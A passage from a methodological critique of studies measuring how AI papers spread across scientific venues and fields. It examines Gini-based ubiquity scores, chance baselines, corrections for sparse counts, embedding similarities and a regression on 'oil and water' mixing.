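Another problem is that papers come in whole numbers. If a field has 1,000 venues and 100 AI papers, at least 900 venues must have none, so the Gini coefficient will be at least 0.9, however open the editors are to AI.

The Poisson distribution shows how much inequality to expect from chance. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If a venue publishes λ AI papers a year on average, the probability that it publishes exactly k of them in a given year is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. Suppose that all venues are the same size and equally open to AI, so that λ is the same for all of them. Vila and Saulo give the Gini coefficient of such counts as

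G = e^(−2λ) [I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most spreadsheet programs can compute. They also give a formula that is easier to work by hand. Let F(k) be the probability that a venue has k AI papers or fewer. Then

G = [F(0)(1 − F(0)) + F(1)(1 − F(1)) + F(2)(1 − F(2)) + …] / λ

For an average of 0.1 AI papers per venue, F(0) is 0.905, F(1) is 0.995 and F(2) is 0.9998. The first three products are 0.0861, 0.0047 and 0.0002, and the rest are negligible. Dividing their sum, 0.0910, by 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0.91. The same calculation for other averages gives the following results.

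| Average number of AI papers per venue | Venues with no AI papers | Gini coefficient | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every row describes a field whose venues are all equally open to AI, yet ubiquity rises from 0.09 to 0.75 as AI papers become more common. An increase in prevalence can therefore raise ubiquity by itself, and Duede and colleagues measured ubiquity while prevalence was rising steeply.

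Real specialties are often in the upper part of the table. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* covers 491 papers published in 218 journals between 1986 and 2024, including 19 from 2018 and 101 from 2023. If each paper had been equally likely to appear in any of the 218 journals, the expected coefficient would have been about 0.92 in 2018 and 0.69 in 2023. Ubiquity would have risen from 0.08 to 0.31 in five years, with no change in any journal's relative openness to AI. The 218 journals also exclude those that published none of the papers, and including them would make the counts even sparser.

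The length of the period matters for the same reason. *Development trends and knowledge framework of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in oncology* lists 7,923 papers in 1,592 journals and other sources from 1992 to 2022. That is about five papers per source overall, but only 0.16 in an average year. If papers were allocated to sources at random, the expected coefficient would be 0.25 for the pooled papers and 0.86 for the average year. Comparing a yearly figure for one field with a pooled figure for another could easily show a large difference caused only by the different lengths of the periods.

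Chance could explain more or less of the rise in ubiquity that Duede and colleagues found, depending on the size of the venues. If every venue were equally open to AI and published 100 papers a year, the rise in prevalence from about 0.65% to nearly 9% would raise ubiquity from 0.38 to 0.81. With only ten papers a year per venue, ubiquity would rise from 0.06 to 0.45.

The observed mean of 0.15 is far below the scores for venues of 100 papers, which would suggest that AI papers really are concentrated, but well within the range for venues of ten papers, where it could be due to chance. In early 2023, Semantic Scholar had an average of only about 73 papers linked to each venue, over all years of publication, so many of its venues must be tiny. The low average and the rise are hard to interpret without the sizes of the venues in each field. The same doubt applies to Duede and colleagues' regression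 relating ubiquity to similarity in subject matter.

Duede and colleagues' word list must wrongly count some papers as AI papers. If those papers are scattered across all venues, they add to the effect by making AI look more widespread than it is.

### What the formula counts

Duede and colleagues define xᵢ as "the percentage of AI-engaged papers for the iᵗʰ journal". This could mean the percentage of the journal's papers that are about AI, as in the examples above, or the percentage of the field's AI papers that the journal published. Their description of the extremes doesn't make clear which they mean. They say the coefficient is 0 when AI papers are distributed over all venues "in equal proportions", and 1 when one venue publishes all of the field's AI papers.

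The two readings agree when all venues are the same size, but otherwise they can differ widely. If one journal publishes 1,000 papers a year and four others publish 100 each, all with an AI share of 5%, the coefficient is 0 on the first reading because the shares are equal. It is 0.51 on the second reading because the journals publish 50, 5, 5, 5 and 5 AI papers. AI is equally common in all five journals, so the 0.51 reflects the size of the largest journal rather than a concentration of AI. In the invented field with a new AI journal, the readings happen to be closer, at 0.68 and 0.76.

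The first reading measures diffusion better, but it gives a journal with ten papers the same weight as one with 10,000. A single AI paper gives the small journal an AI share of 10%, so small venues can move from the bottom of the list to near the top from one year to the next.

Giving every venue the same weight can also hide widespread AI research. Suppose a field has nine journals with 20 papers each and one with 2,000. In the large journal, 15% of papers are AI papers, and the others have none. Ubiquity is 0.10 on either reading, although the large journal publishes 92% of the field's papers and may draw authors from all of its specialties. An analyst could reduce this problem by weighting each venue by its number of papers or by leaving out venues below a minimum size.

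Duede and colleagues also used a new list of venues for each year. Journals open, close, merge and change names, and the database covers some years better than others. If five venues with no AI papers join the original five, the coefficient rises from 0.28 to 0.64. The added venues might be newly founded journals, or old ones that the database has only just begun to cover. Because Duede and colleagues could classify only papers with English abstracts, a journal might also enter or leave the list when its publisher starts or stops supplying them.

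### Comparing the spread with chance

Criminologists have faced the same problem with rare events. A rare crime has to be absent from most streets, so it can look concentrated even when it is spread evenly. This matters for the many studies that found that a small fraction of a city's streets accounts for most of its crime, a pattern some had proposed as a law. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides happened on the same segment, 0.25% of segments would account for all of them.

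In *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, Prieto Curiel (2019) compared common measures of concentration with the values they would take if crimes were distributed completely at random. Most of the measures mainly reflected how rare crime is or how much it fluctuates, and Prieto Curiel concluded that they could not be used to compare regions, types of crime or periods. Duede and colleagues compare periods, using ubiquity in 1985 and 2022.

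One remedy is to leave out the places with no crime, but Chalfin and colleagues found that this only reduces the bias. In the Poisson example, with an average of one AI paper per venue, the coefficient is 0.52. If the analyst drops the empty venues, it is still 0.25, because some of the remaining venues have one AI paper and others have two or three by chance.

Chalfin and colleagues instead assigned crimes to street segments at random and compared the real concentration with that of the random assignment. In New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, most types of crime were still concentrated, but sometimes much less than earlier studies had found.

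The analyst could leave every paper in its venue and shuffle the AI labels among the field's papers for that year. This would preserve each venue's size and the field's number of AI papers. The analyst would then compute the Gini coefficient, repeat the shuffle perhaps a thousand times, and compare the average coefficient with the one for the real labels. This comparison would account for both small venues and sparse counts.

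Comparing the Gini coefficient with the value expected by chance could change the conclusion considerably. In an invented example, a field's 1,000 equal-sized journals publish 100 AI papers in an early year, with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, and 5,000 in a later year, with a coefficient of 0.60. Ubiquity, which is one minus the coefficient, rises eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40. But allocating the papers at random would give coefficients of about 0.91 and 0.25, so the excess over chance grows from 0.04 to 0.35.

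That comparison exaggerates in the other direction, because the excess in the early year could have been at most 0.09. The excess was 44% of its largest possible value in the early year and 47% in the later one. Relative to chance, the AI papers are about as concentrated as before, and nearly all of the rise in ubiquity came from their greater number. Another check is to draw 100 of the later 5,000 AI papers at random, many times over, and see whether their coefficient is still about 0.95. Ecologists use this method, called rarefaction, to compare the variety of species in samples of different sizes.

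How far the concentration of AI papers exceeds chance is more informative than a significance test. Chalfin and colleagues point out that when there are many events, random allocation gives almost the same result every time, so even a small amount of real concentration falls outside the range of chance.

Random allocation is also a strict standard, because papers on almost any subject are concentrated in a few core journals, a pattern known as Bradford's law. *A bibliometric study for global hotspots and trends in animal-assisted interventions (1983–2023)* covers 405 articles, from 231 journals, on the use of animals in therapy and similar work. The top 11 journals published 138 of them, or 34.1%. If each journal had published one article and the other 174 had been distributed among the journals at random, the top 11 would have published only about 11%. That difference alone is not evidence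 of a bubble. AI papers should therefore also be compared with papers on another method that has already spread through the field, such as a common statistical technique. If the AI papers were no more concentrated than those, being more concentrated than chance would predict would not be a sign of a bubble.

### Correcting the coefficient for sparse counts

Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, proposed a correction that needs no simulation. The usual coefficient measures how far a distribution is from perfect equality. When there are fewer crimes than places, perfect equality is impossible, so they measured the distance from the most equal distribution that could occur. For n places and c crimes, their corrected coefficient is

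G′ = max(n/c, 1) × (G − 1) + 1

If crimes outnumber places, the correction leaves the coefficient G unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies 1 − G by n/c, the number of places per crime. For AI papers, 1 − G is the ubiquity score, so the correction would multiply ubiquity by the number of venues per AI paper. The correction applies to counts of papers, not to each venue's AI share.

In Bernasco and Steenbeek's simplest example, five crimes happen in five of ten places. The ordinary coefficient is 0.5, but the corrected one is 0 because five crimes can't be spread more evenly than that. They then compared break-ins and assaults recorded by police on the 14,375 street segments of The Hague between 2007 and 2009. The 37,121 break-ins had a coefficient of 0.73, and the 7,135 assaults had one of 0.86. The correction left the figure for break-ins unchanged but lowered the one for assaults to 0.72, which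 shows that assaults had looked more concentrated only because there were fewer of them.

Chance still affects the corrected coefficient. If AI papers are distributed at random among equally open venues, the corrected coefficient rises from 0.09 at an average of 0.1 AI papers per venue to 0.35 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 1, then falls to 0.25 at 5. A field that went from 0.1 to 1 AI papers per venue would therefore appear to become much more concentrated, even though its venues remained equally open to AI. The ordinary coefficient would fall from 0.91 to 0.52, wrongly indicating diffusion.

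In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues tested both coefficients on simulated crimes in 1,000 places, where they had set the true concentration themselves. The ordinary coefficient was too high when there were few crimes. As the number of crimes increased, the corrected coefficient went from too low to too high, then approached the true value.

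Their method tries to estimate the inequality of the underlying crime rates instead of the inequality of the counts. It assumes that each place has a constant rate and that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive amounts. They fit a curve to the observed counts to find the gamma distribution's shape, then compute that distribution's Gini coefficient. In the simulations, the top 5% of places truly accounted for about 22% of crime. The usual method of adding up the observed counts needed several thousand crimes to come close to that figure, while their method needed a few hundred. For Chicago, their estimate of the yearly concentration of homicide was less than half the estimate from the usual method.

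A version for AI papers would have to account for how many papers each venue publishes, since a large journal will have more AI papers than a small one even if it is no more open to them. The gamma distribution might also fit poorly in the case at issue, a field with hundreds of ordinary journals and a few that publish only AI. Mohler and colleagues describe an alternative by Curiel and Bishop that sorts places into a few groups, each with its own rate, which would probably suit such a field better. If 98% of venues averaged two AI papers a year and 2% averaged 100, the coefficient of the underlying rates would be 0.49, regardless of how many papers happened to appear in a particular year.

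### Old venues and new ones

The Gini coefficient can't show where growth came from, even after a perfect correction for chance. To answer that, the analyst can compare two years and divide the growth into parts. Venues that existed in both years are old, and those that appeared in between are new. Then

growth in AI papers = growth in old venues + AI papers in new venues − AI papers lost with closed venues

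The number of AI papers in an old venue can grow because AI's share of its papers rises or because it publishes more papers of every kind. The first effect is the change in its AI share multiplied by its average total number of papers over the two years. The second is the change in its total number of papers multiplied by its average AI share. The two effects add up exactly to the venue's growth in AI papers.

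In the invented field, when all ten journals share in the growth, each grows from 100 papers to 120, and its AI share rises from 2% to 16.7%. The rise in share accounts for 110 × 14.7% = 16.1 of the added AI papers per journal, and the growth in size accounts for 20 × 9.3% = 1.9. The table gives the totals for both histories.

| Source of additional AI papers | Growth in all journals | Growth in one new journal |
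|---|---|---|
| Higher AI share in old journals | 161 | 9 |
| More papers in old journals | 19 | 1 |
| New journals | 0 | 170 |
| Total | 180 | 180 |

Increases in old journals' AI shares account for 90% of the growth in one history and 5% in the other. Small counts in individual journals would not bias these totals, because chance gains in some journals tend to cancel chance losses in others.

The share of growth that comes from new venues depends on the years compared. A large general journal founded in 2006 counts as new if the comparison starts in 1985 but not if it starts in 2010. Over 38 years, much of a field's growth of any kind will be in journals that did not exist at the start, and many of those have no special connection to AI. The analyst should therefore also calculate how much of the growth in papers without AI took place in new venues. If new venues account for 60% of the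 growth in both kinds of paper, their role in the growth of AI is not unusual. If they account for 90% of the growth in AI papers and 30% of the growth in the rest, the field has something like the bubble that Duede and colleagues had in mind.

*Unlocking the Potential of AI Researchers in Scientific Discovery* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI research is spreading in older venues. It covers the 145 journals of the Nature Index, a list of respected journals in the natural and health sciences that a panel of scientists selects. A search for 50 AI terms found 20,603 AI-related articles among the 1.16 million that these journals published from 2015 to 2024. Over that period, the yearly number of AI-related articles rose fifteenfold, and their share of all articles rose twelvefold, to 2.72% in 2024.

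New AI journals cannot explain this rise, because the list of journals stayed the same throughout, except to the extent that some of the 145 opened during the decade. AI researchers moving into these journals also explain little of it, since an AI institute was the first affiliation on an average of only 5.66% of the AI-related articles over the last three years. Most of the growth apparently came from scientists already in these fields.

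Yu and colleagues also counted the journals above certain thresholds. Of the 145 journals, 16 had an AI share above 5%, and five of those were above 9%. The highest share was 15.87%, in *Nature Methods* in 2024. The differences between journals are mostly real rather than due to chance, since the journals published about 800 articles a year on average. At a share of 2.72%, a journal of that size would be expected to publish about 22 AI-related articles, and it would rarely reach the 40 needed for 5% by chance. AI has grown well beyond a few new outlets, but its share is much higher in some established journals than in others.

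The 145 journals are not typical, though, because they are prestigious and most are large. Ordinary specialist journals might have been slower to take up AI, or might have accepted many weaker papers. Yu and colleagues looked only at journals on the list, so they also can't say what fraction of each field's growth took place in new journals.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and small venues can cross it by chance, because a single AI paper puts a journal with ten papers above 5%. A useful count would therefore set a minimum venue size and report results for several thresholds. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* plots the AI share of each neuroscience journal by year and finds 23 journals in which AI papers make up more than 10% of all publications up to 2019. Similar plots for other fields would make it easy to see whether the AI share of older journals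 was changing or new journals were only being added.

Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, came closer to comparing the distribution of AI papers with chance. For each journal, they calculated how many AI papers it would have if AI papers were distributed in proportion to all papers. They then divided the difference between the actual and expected numbers by the sum of the two. A journal with six AI papers and an expected two would score (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is −1 for a journal with no AI papers and approaches 1 when the actual number far exceeds the expected number.

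In every broad group of disciplines, the journals with the most AI papers included many that specialise in computational methods. The papers were concentrated, but in journals where one would expect a computational technique to appear first. The data stop in 2017, before most of the growth in AI papers.

Gargiulo and colleagues compared the number of AI papers in each journal with the expected number but did not allow for random variation. A small journal with an expected 0.1 AI papers would score −1 if it published none and 0.82 if it published one. Small journals' scores would therefore be scattered over almost the whole range even if AI papers were distributed at random.

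Neither a later version of Duede and colleagues' 2024 preprint nor any other study appears to have compared the spread of AI papers across venues with random allocation or corrected it for sparse counts. Castro-Torres and colleagues have newer data, up to 2024, but they measured concentration by topic, not venue. Existing evidence shows that AI papers have reached many established venues and that their share in leading journals has grown about twelvefold in a decade. But nobody has measured how much of each field's growth came from new venues, or how much of the rise in ubiquity would have happened by chance as AI papers became more common.

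## Whether AI papers resemble the rest of their field

A journal can publish AI papers next to its other papers even if the two have little in common. Duede and colleagues therefore compared the subject matter of AI papers with that of other papers, using embeddings of about 77 million papers. They concluded that AI research is "spreading out over fields, but not mixing well" with other work. Their similarity scores show a gap between AI papers and other papers that widened in most fields, but the evidence is much weaker for their claim that AI spreads as the gap widens.

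### Three similarities

Each SPECTER2 embedding is a list of 768 numbers. For each field and year, Duede and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the AI papers into one centroid and those of the other papers into another. They computed three cosine similarities, using the centroid of computer science's AI papers from the same year as a reference.

| | Centroids compared | Mean | Standard deviation |
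|---|---|---|---|
| AI-paper similarity | The field's AI papers and computer science's AI papers | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Other-paper similarity | The field's other papers and computer science's AI papers | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Inner similarity | The field's AI papers and its other papers | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The reference point helps distinguish two ways a field can take up AI. If chemists start treating their problems as computer scientists would, chemistry's AI papers should become more similar to computer science papers. If they write about AI in chemistry's own terms, those papers should remain similar to the rest of chemistry.

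On average, a field's AI papers are much more similar to the rest of the field (0.94) than to AI papers in computer science (0.71). This is unsurprising, since chemistry journals, for example, publish papers that chemists recognise as chemistry. The case for oil and water depends on how these similarities changed between 1985 and the end of the data.

| Field | Change in AI-paper similarity | Change in other-paper similarity | Change in inner similarity |
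|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | +42.7% | +9.6% | −12.7% |
| Materials science | +42.9% | +5.0% | −9.6% |
| Chemistry | +42.9% | +14.0% | −6.4% |
| Medicine | +37.4% | +25.3% | −6.2% |
| Political science | +7.5% | −15.8% | −3.2% |
| Art | −14.1% | −3.0% | +0.1% |
| Psychology | +3.7% | +2.1% | +0.6% |
| Linguistics | −9.2% | −9.2% | +1.7% |
| Philosophy | −18.5% | −9.9% | +3.1% |

Inner similarity fell in 16 of the 20 fields, all except art, psychology, linguistics and philosophy. In chemistry and environmental science, AI papers moved towards computer science much faster than other papers did, and so away from the rest of their own field. In philosophy, AI papers moved away from computer science and closer to other philosophy. Perhaps philosophers began writing less about how AI systems work and more about what those systems mean for ethics or knowledge.

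The percentages make the changes in inner similarity look smaller than they are, because a cosine near 1 changes little as the angle grows. If environmental science's inner similarity had started at 0.97, a fall of 12.7% would have taken it to 0.85, and the angle between the two centroids would have grown from 14 to 32 degrees.

The reference point, computer science's AI papers, also changes. Those papers covered different subjects in 2022 than in 1985, so a field's similarity to them can rise or fall even if the field itself stays the same. In linguistics, AI papers and other papers both lost 9.2% of their similarity to computer science, which could easily happen if only computer science had changed. For fields whose non-AI papers became more similar to computer science, Duede and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that computer scientists have taken up more problems from other disciplines.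 Comparing every year's papers with computer science's AI papers from a single year would show whether the field or computer science had changed.

Centroids also don't measure how varied each group is. Suppose each paper is represented by two numbers, with a field's AI papers at (1, 3) and (3, 1) and its other papers all at (2, 2). Both centroids are at (2, 2), so inner similarity is 1, the maximum, although each AI paper has a similarity of only 0.89 to the other papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues cite the embedding analysis as showing that AI papers are less heterogeneous than other papers, but it compared only the averages of the two groups.

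### The regression behind "oil and water"

To connect mixing with spreading, Duede and colleagues ran a regression on the ubiquity score, which is higher when AI papers are spread more evenly over a field's venues. Writing A for AI-paper similarity, N for other-paper similarity and S for inner similarity, they estimated

ubiquity = 1.904A + 2.111N − 0.548S − 3.178(A × N) + field constant + error

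The field constant, or fixed effect, accounts for any lasting difference between fields, such as chemistry having larger journals than art. The coefficients therefore reflect changes within fields over time.

Duede and colleagues took the first two coefficients to mean that AI spreads across more venues when either a field's AI papers or its other papers become more like computer science's AI papers. The negative interaction term, A × N, means that the gain is smaller when both do so at once. The negative coefficient on S means that ubiquity rises as the two groups grow apart. They concluded that AI spreads faster only when the two groups move in opposite directions.

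Because the equation has an interaction term, however, the first two coefficients can't be interpreted on their own. The slope for A is 1.904 − 3.178N, and the slope for N is 2.111 − 3.178A. So 1.904 is the slope for A only when N is zero, and N is never close to zero. It has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

| Value of the other similarity | Slope for AI-paper similarity | Slope for other-paper similarity |
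|---|---|---|
| Zero | +1.90 | +2.11 |
| One standard deviation below its mean | +0.35 | +0.14 |
| At its mean | +0.12 | −0.15 |
| One standard deviation above its mean | −0.10 | −0.43 |

When both similarities are at their means, a rise of 0.1 in AI-paper similarity is associated with a rise of only 0.012 in ubiquity. The same rise in other-paper similarity is associated with a fall of 0.015, even though its main coefficient is positive and larger than the one for AI-paper similarity. The slope for AI-paper similarity changes sign at N = 0.60 and the slope for other-paper similarity at A = 0.66, both within one standard deviation of the mean.

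These means include computer science, which the regression seems to leave out. Computer science's AI papers are compared with themselves, so their AI-paper similarity is always 1. The regression has 741 observations, which fits the other 19 fields over 39 years. That would mean it includes 2023, which Duede and colleagues had meant to exclude as incomplete. Without computer science, the mean of A is about 0.69 and the mean of N is probably about 0.54. The slopes are then about +0.19 and −0.10, so their signs stay the same. The published table doesn't show how the errors in the coefficients are correlated, so it is unclear whether either slope differs reliably from zero.

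The recalculated slopes fit the oil-and-water idea better than the main coefficients do. In an average field and year, ubiquity is higher when AI papers are closer to computer science and other papers are farther from it. But the associations are small. Ubiquity, which has a standard deviation of 0.09, is 0.016 higher when inner similarity is one standard deviation lower.

The claim that AI spreads faster *only* when a field's AI papers and its other papers move apart also conflicts with the results for individual fields. Both groups moved towards computer science's AI papers in 11 fields and away from them in five. They moved in opposite directions only in history, mathematics and political science. Yet ubiquity rose in every field, including the four where the two groups became more alike.

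### Trends that rise and fall together

The regression has a constant for each field but not for each year. This matters because ubiquity rose and inner similarity fell in almost every field, and any two series with steady trends will appear related.

Suppose ubiquity in two fields rises from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.30 over three years. Inner similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.94 to 0.92 in the first field, and from 0.97 to 0.96 to 0.95 in the second. A regression with a constant for each field gives a slope of −6, so each drop of 0.01 in inner similarity seems to bring 0.06 more ubiquity. But AI spreads just as quickly in the second field, where inner similarity falls only half as fast. Adding a constant for each year makes the regression compare the fields within the same year, and the slope becomes zero.

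Duede and colleagues would have found an association with almost anything that has risen or fallen steadily since 1985. One example is the number of AI papers, which their regression omits even though an increase in that number can raise ubiquity by chance alone. *Translating AI into scientific impact*, which studies citations to papers that draw on AI research, includes a constant for each field and each year in its main regressions.

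The four terms explain 11.9% of the variation in ubiquity within fields (R-squared). An association can be real even when this figure is low, but ubiquity rose so rapidly in the last decade that the calendar year alone would probably explain more of the variation.

The standard errors may also be too small. A field's ubiquity in 2015 is a good guide to its ubiquity in 2016, so 39 years of data contain much less information than 39 independent observations would. Duede and colleagues don't mention adjusting for this. Even without an adjustment, the coefficient on inner similarity is only 2.9 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, although the table marks it as significant at the 0.001 level. An adjustment could easily make the coefficient insignificant.

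### Small samples and wrongly labelled papers

The fall in inner similarity could be real even if its link to ubiquity is doubtful. Two sources of error affect the measured fall in opposite directions.

The first is that the early centroids rest on few papers. AI papers were rare in the 1980s, and a small field such as art may have had only a handful a year. Suppose that a field's AI papers were just a random sample of n papers from the field, so that the true inner similarity was 1. If two of the field's papers have an average similarity of r, the measured inner similarity would be about

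1 / √(1 + (1 − r)/(rn))

With r = 0.8, this value is 0.89 for a single paper, 0.98 for five papers and 0.999 for a hundred. Small samples therefore lower inner similarity in the early years, so they can't have caused the later fall and, if anything, make it look smaller than it was.

Small samples would lower AI-paper similarity and inner similarity by about the same factor. But inner similarity was already high in the early years, so that factor can't have been far below 1. Sampling noise can therefore explain only a few percentage points of the 43% rise in chemistry's AI-paper similarity.

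The second error comes from papers that the word list wrongly counts as AI papers. Suppose 0.2% of a field's papers match the list by accident every year, while real AI papers grow from 0.2% to 8% of the field. Ordinary papers would make up half of the labelled papers at the start, but only about one in 40 at the end. If real AI papers always had a similarity of 0.90 to the rest of the field, the measured inner similarity would start at 0.97, because the ordinary papers move the centroid towards the field. It would fall to 0.90 as the ordinary papers' share shrank.

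That is a fall of about 7%, larger than the fall in most of the 20 fields, with no change in how well AI papers fit their field. The same error would make AI papers seem to move closer to computer science. The size of this effect depends on the word list's precision, which is unknown. Reading a few hundred labelled abstracts from the 1980s would give a good estimate of that precision.

### What the embedding model contributes

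Raw cosine similarities from models like SPECTER2 are often high, so a similarity of 0.94 may not mean that papers are unusually alike. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, which also uses SPECTER2, papers from outside computer science have an average similarity of about 0.88 to the AI papers they cite. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024), which uses the older SPECTER model, reports percentile ranks because raw similarities can be hard to interpret.

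Cosines may be high because all the papers lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes that the average cosine approaches 1 when the average of the data is far from the origin, whatever the shape of the data. Two papers at (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98. If we move the origin to their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine falls to −1 even though the papers haven't changed.

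The choice of origin can also reverse comparisons between real disciplines. In *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, Treny Ortega (2026) tested ten models, including SPECTER2, on 500,000 papers from 26 disciplines. For 80.6% of the pairs of disciplines, at least two models consistently disagreed about which discipline's papers pointed in more varied directions. After Treny Ortega moved the origin to the average paper, the figure fell to 46.5%, and only about half of the original disagreements remained.

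The models' layouts matched much more closely for whole disciplines than for individual papers. On a scale where 1 means identical layouts, average agreement was 0.94 for the centroids of disciplines, compared with 0.63 for the centroids of randomly formed groups. For individual papers within a discipline, it was also about 0.63, and two models shared only about eight of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours. Inner similarity is between these cases because it compares averages, but of two groups within the same field. Another model might well show the same fall in chemistry, but it might rank the 20 fields differently.

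SPECTER2 also learned from citations. Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022), in *SciRepEval*, describe how they trained it on 6.2 million sets of three papers from 23 fields. Each set has a starting paper, a paper that it cites and a paper that it doesn't cite. The training penalty is

max(distance to cited paper − distance to uncited paper + 1, 0)

If the cited paper is at distance 3 and the uncited one is at 5, the penalty is zero. If the uncited one is at 3.5 instead, the penalty is 0.5, and training moves the cited paper closer or the uncited one farther away. Some of the uncited papers were chosen to be difficult. They were cited by a paper that the starting paper cites, but not by the starting paper itself.

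This training probably pulls AI papers towards computer science. About three-quarters of papers using AI methods cite computer science, but Castro-Torres and colleagues found that under 30% of other papers do. A chemist who trains a neural network will usually cite the source of the method. SPECTER2 would learn from many such cases to place chemistry abstracts that mention neural networks closer to computer science, even if the rest of the paper is ordinary chemistry.

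The training does have benefits. In *A Semantic Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026), groups formed from SPECTER2 embeddings matched a standard international list of research fields better than groups formed from word counts did. But both matches were modest, at 0.195 for SPECTER2 and 0.123 for word counts on a scale from 0 to 1.

A more basic problem is that Duede and colleagues selected AI papers by words in their abstracts and then compared them with other papers using embeddings of the same abstracts. Papers that share a vocabulary tend to have similar embeddings, so the selection method itself produces some of the separation between AI papers and the rest of their field. It also misses the AI work that is probably best integrated, such as the hospital statistician's paper, which mentions machine learning only in its methods section and is therefore counted as a non-AI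 paper.

As with the spread over venues, an older method could serve as a baseline for how much separation to expect. An analyst could compute the inner similarity of medical papers whose abstracts mention "logistic regression". If it were also about 0.94, the average gap for AI papers would not be unusual.

### A separate enclave or a method with its own vocabulary

If the gap is real and has widened, a field's AI researchers might form an enclave, writing for one another and for computer scientists while the rest of the field continues its work without them. That would be close to concentrated growth, even if their papers appeared in many journals. The gap could also arise because researchers are applying AI as a new method to their field's usual questions, with terms that other papers don't yet use. Early papers on a new laboratory technique would have stood out in the same way.

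Embeddings can't easily distinguish these possibilities. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that distance between embeddings reflects how a title and abstract present a paper's topic and contribution, whereas citations show how the paper combines earlier sources. An enclave should therefore be visible in the citations too.

The citation evidence somewhat favours the second reading. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that, excluding computer science, AI papers cite work from outside their field about as often as other papers do. So AI papers seem to cite computer science in addition to the usual outside sources rather than in place of them. However, this comparison doesn't cover citations to a paper's own field, which researchers in an enclave would neglect first.

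In most fields, between a third and a half of AI papers also report conventional linear models, such as linear or logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of papers that use only non-AI methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has changed research less than its growth suggests, but it also means that many AI papers contain methods familiar to the rest of their field. This difference may arise partly because researchers often run a simple regression just to show that their neural network does better.

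Nearest neighbours measure mixing more directly than centroids do. *Translating AI into scientific impact* found that, on average, between 34% and 37% of the 50 papers closest to each paper cite AI research, depending on how strong the first author's institution was in AI. These averages appear to cover only papers that cite AI research themselves, which make up roughly 8% of the 12.8 million papers in the study. If so, AI-citing papers cluster together, with about four times as many AI-citing neighbours as an even mixture would give them, but they are not isolated, since nearly two-thirds of their neighbours cite no AI research. SPECTER2 probably exaggerates this clustering because citations influence where it places papers.

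The gap could also be temporary. In *From Division to Unity*, Bao, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied computational social science, which uses computer simulations and large datasets to study society. They classified 11 million papers in sociology, economics, political science and psychology from 1990 to 2021. For each field and year, they compared the SPECTER2 centre of the computational papers with that of the other papers, which is very close to measuring inner similarity.

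The similarity was almost 1 in the 1990s and fell after 2000. From the mid-2010s it recovered in every field except economics. Bao and colleagues also took the 5,000 papers closest to the centre of the computational papers each year, and divided the computational share of those 5,000 by the computational share of all papers. If computational papers were 5% of all papers and 20% of the 5,000, the result would be 4, whereas an even mixture would give 1. This measure rose until 2014 and then declined. Computational social science first became a recognisable cluster and then began to blend in, while its share of sociology and economics papers was growing quickly, so spreading and mixing can happen together.

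The early fall in similarity may be partly due to classification errors. In testing, the classifier wrongly labelled 3.6% of ordinary papers as computational. At that rate, if real computational papers were 0.5% of the total in the early 1990s, mislabelled papers would have outnumbered them seven to one. The group labelled "computational" would then have been mostly ordinary social science, so its centre would have started with a similarity near 1 and moved away from the rest of the field as real computational papers became more common. The later recovery is more convincing, because this error would have made the similarity keep falling.

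Duede and colleagues report the change in each field only between the first and last years, so their figures could not reveal a recovery like this one. A field whose inner similarity fell by 10% and then regained half of the loss would show only a 5% fall. The published averages also end too early to show what happened after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, when many more researchers began to write about AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the analysis with newer papers, a constant for each year or a different embedding model.

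## Whether AI research covers many topics or gathers on a few

AI research can be present in every field and in many journals while most of it is on one topic. Suppose twenty fields each publish 200 AI papers a year in dozens of journals, and 150 of each field's papers are about analysing images, whether of tumours, crystals or old manuscripts. Three-quarters of each field's AI work would then be on one topic. Comparing centroids, as Duede and colleagues did, would not reveal this concentration.

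Two large studies measured the variety of AI papers directly. Castro-Torres and colleagues used OpenAlex's catalogue of topics, while Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used distances between embeddings. Both found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers in the same field, though the size and cause of the gap are less certain.

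### The five most common topics

Castro-Torres and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points between the top-five shares of AI papers and other papers. The gap was about the same whether the other papers used only non-AI methods or reported no method. It was smaller in computer science, education, nursing, and the agricultural and biological sciences, but in the same direction. Each group has its own top five topics, so the topics AI papers gather on may not be the most popular in the rest of the field.

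A top-five share ignores how papers are distributed below fifth place. Shannon entropy takes every topic into account. If p₁ to pₙ are the shares of papers on n topics, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

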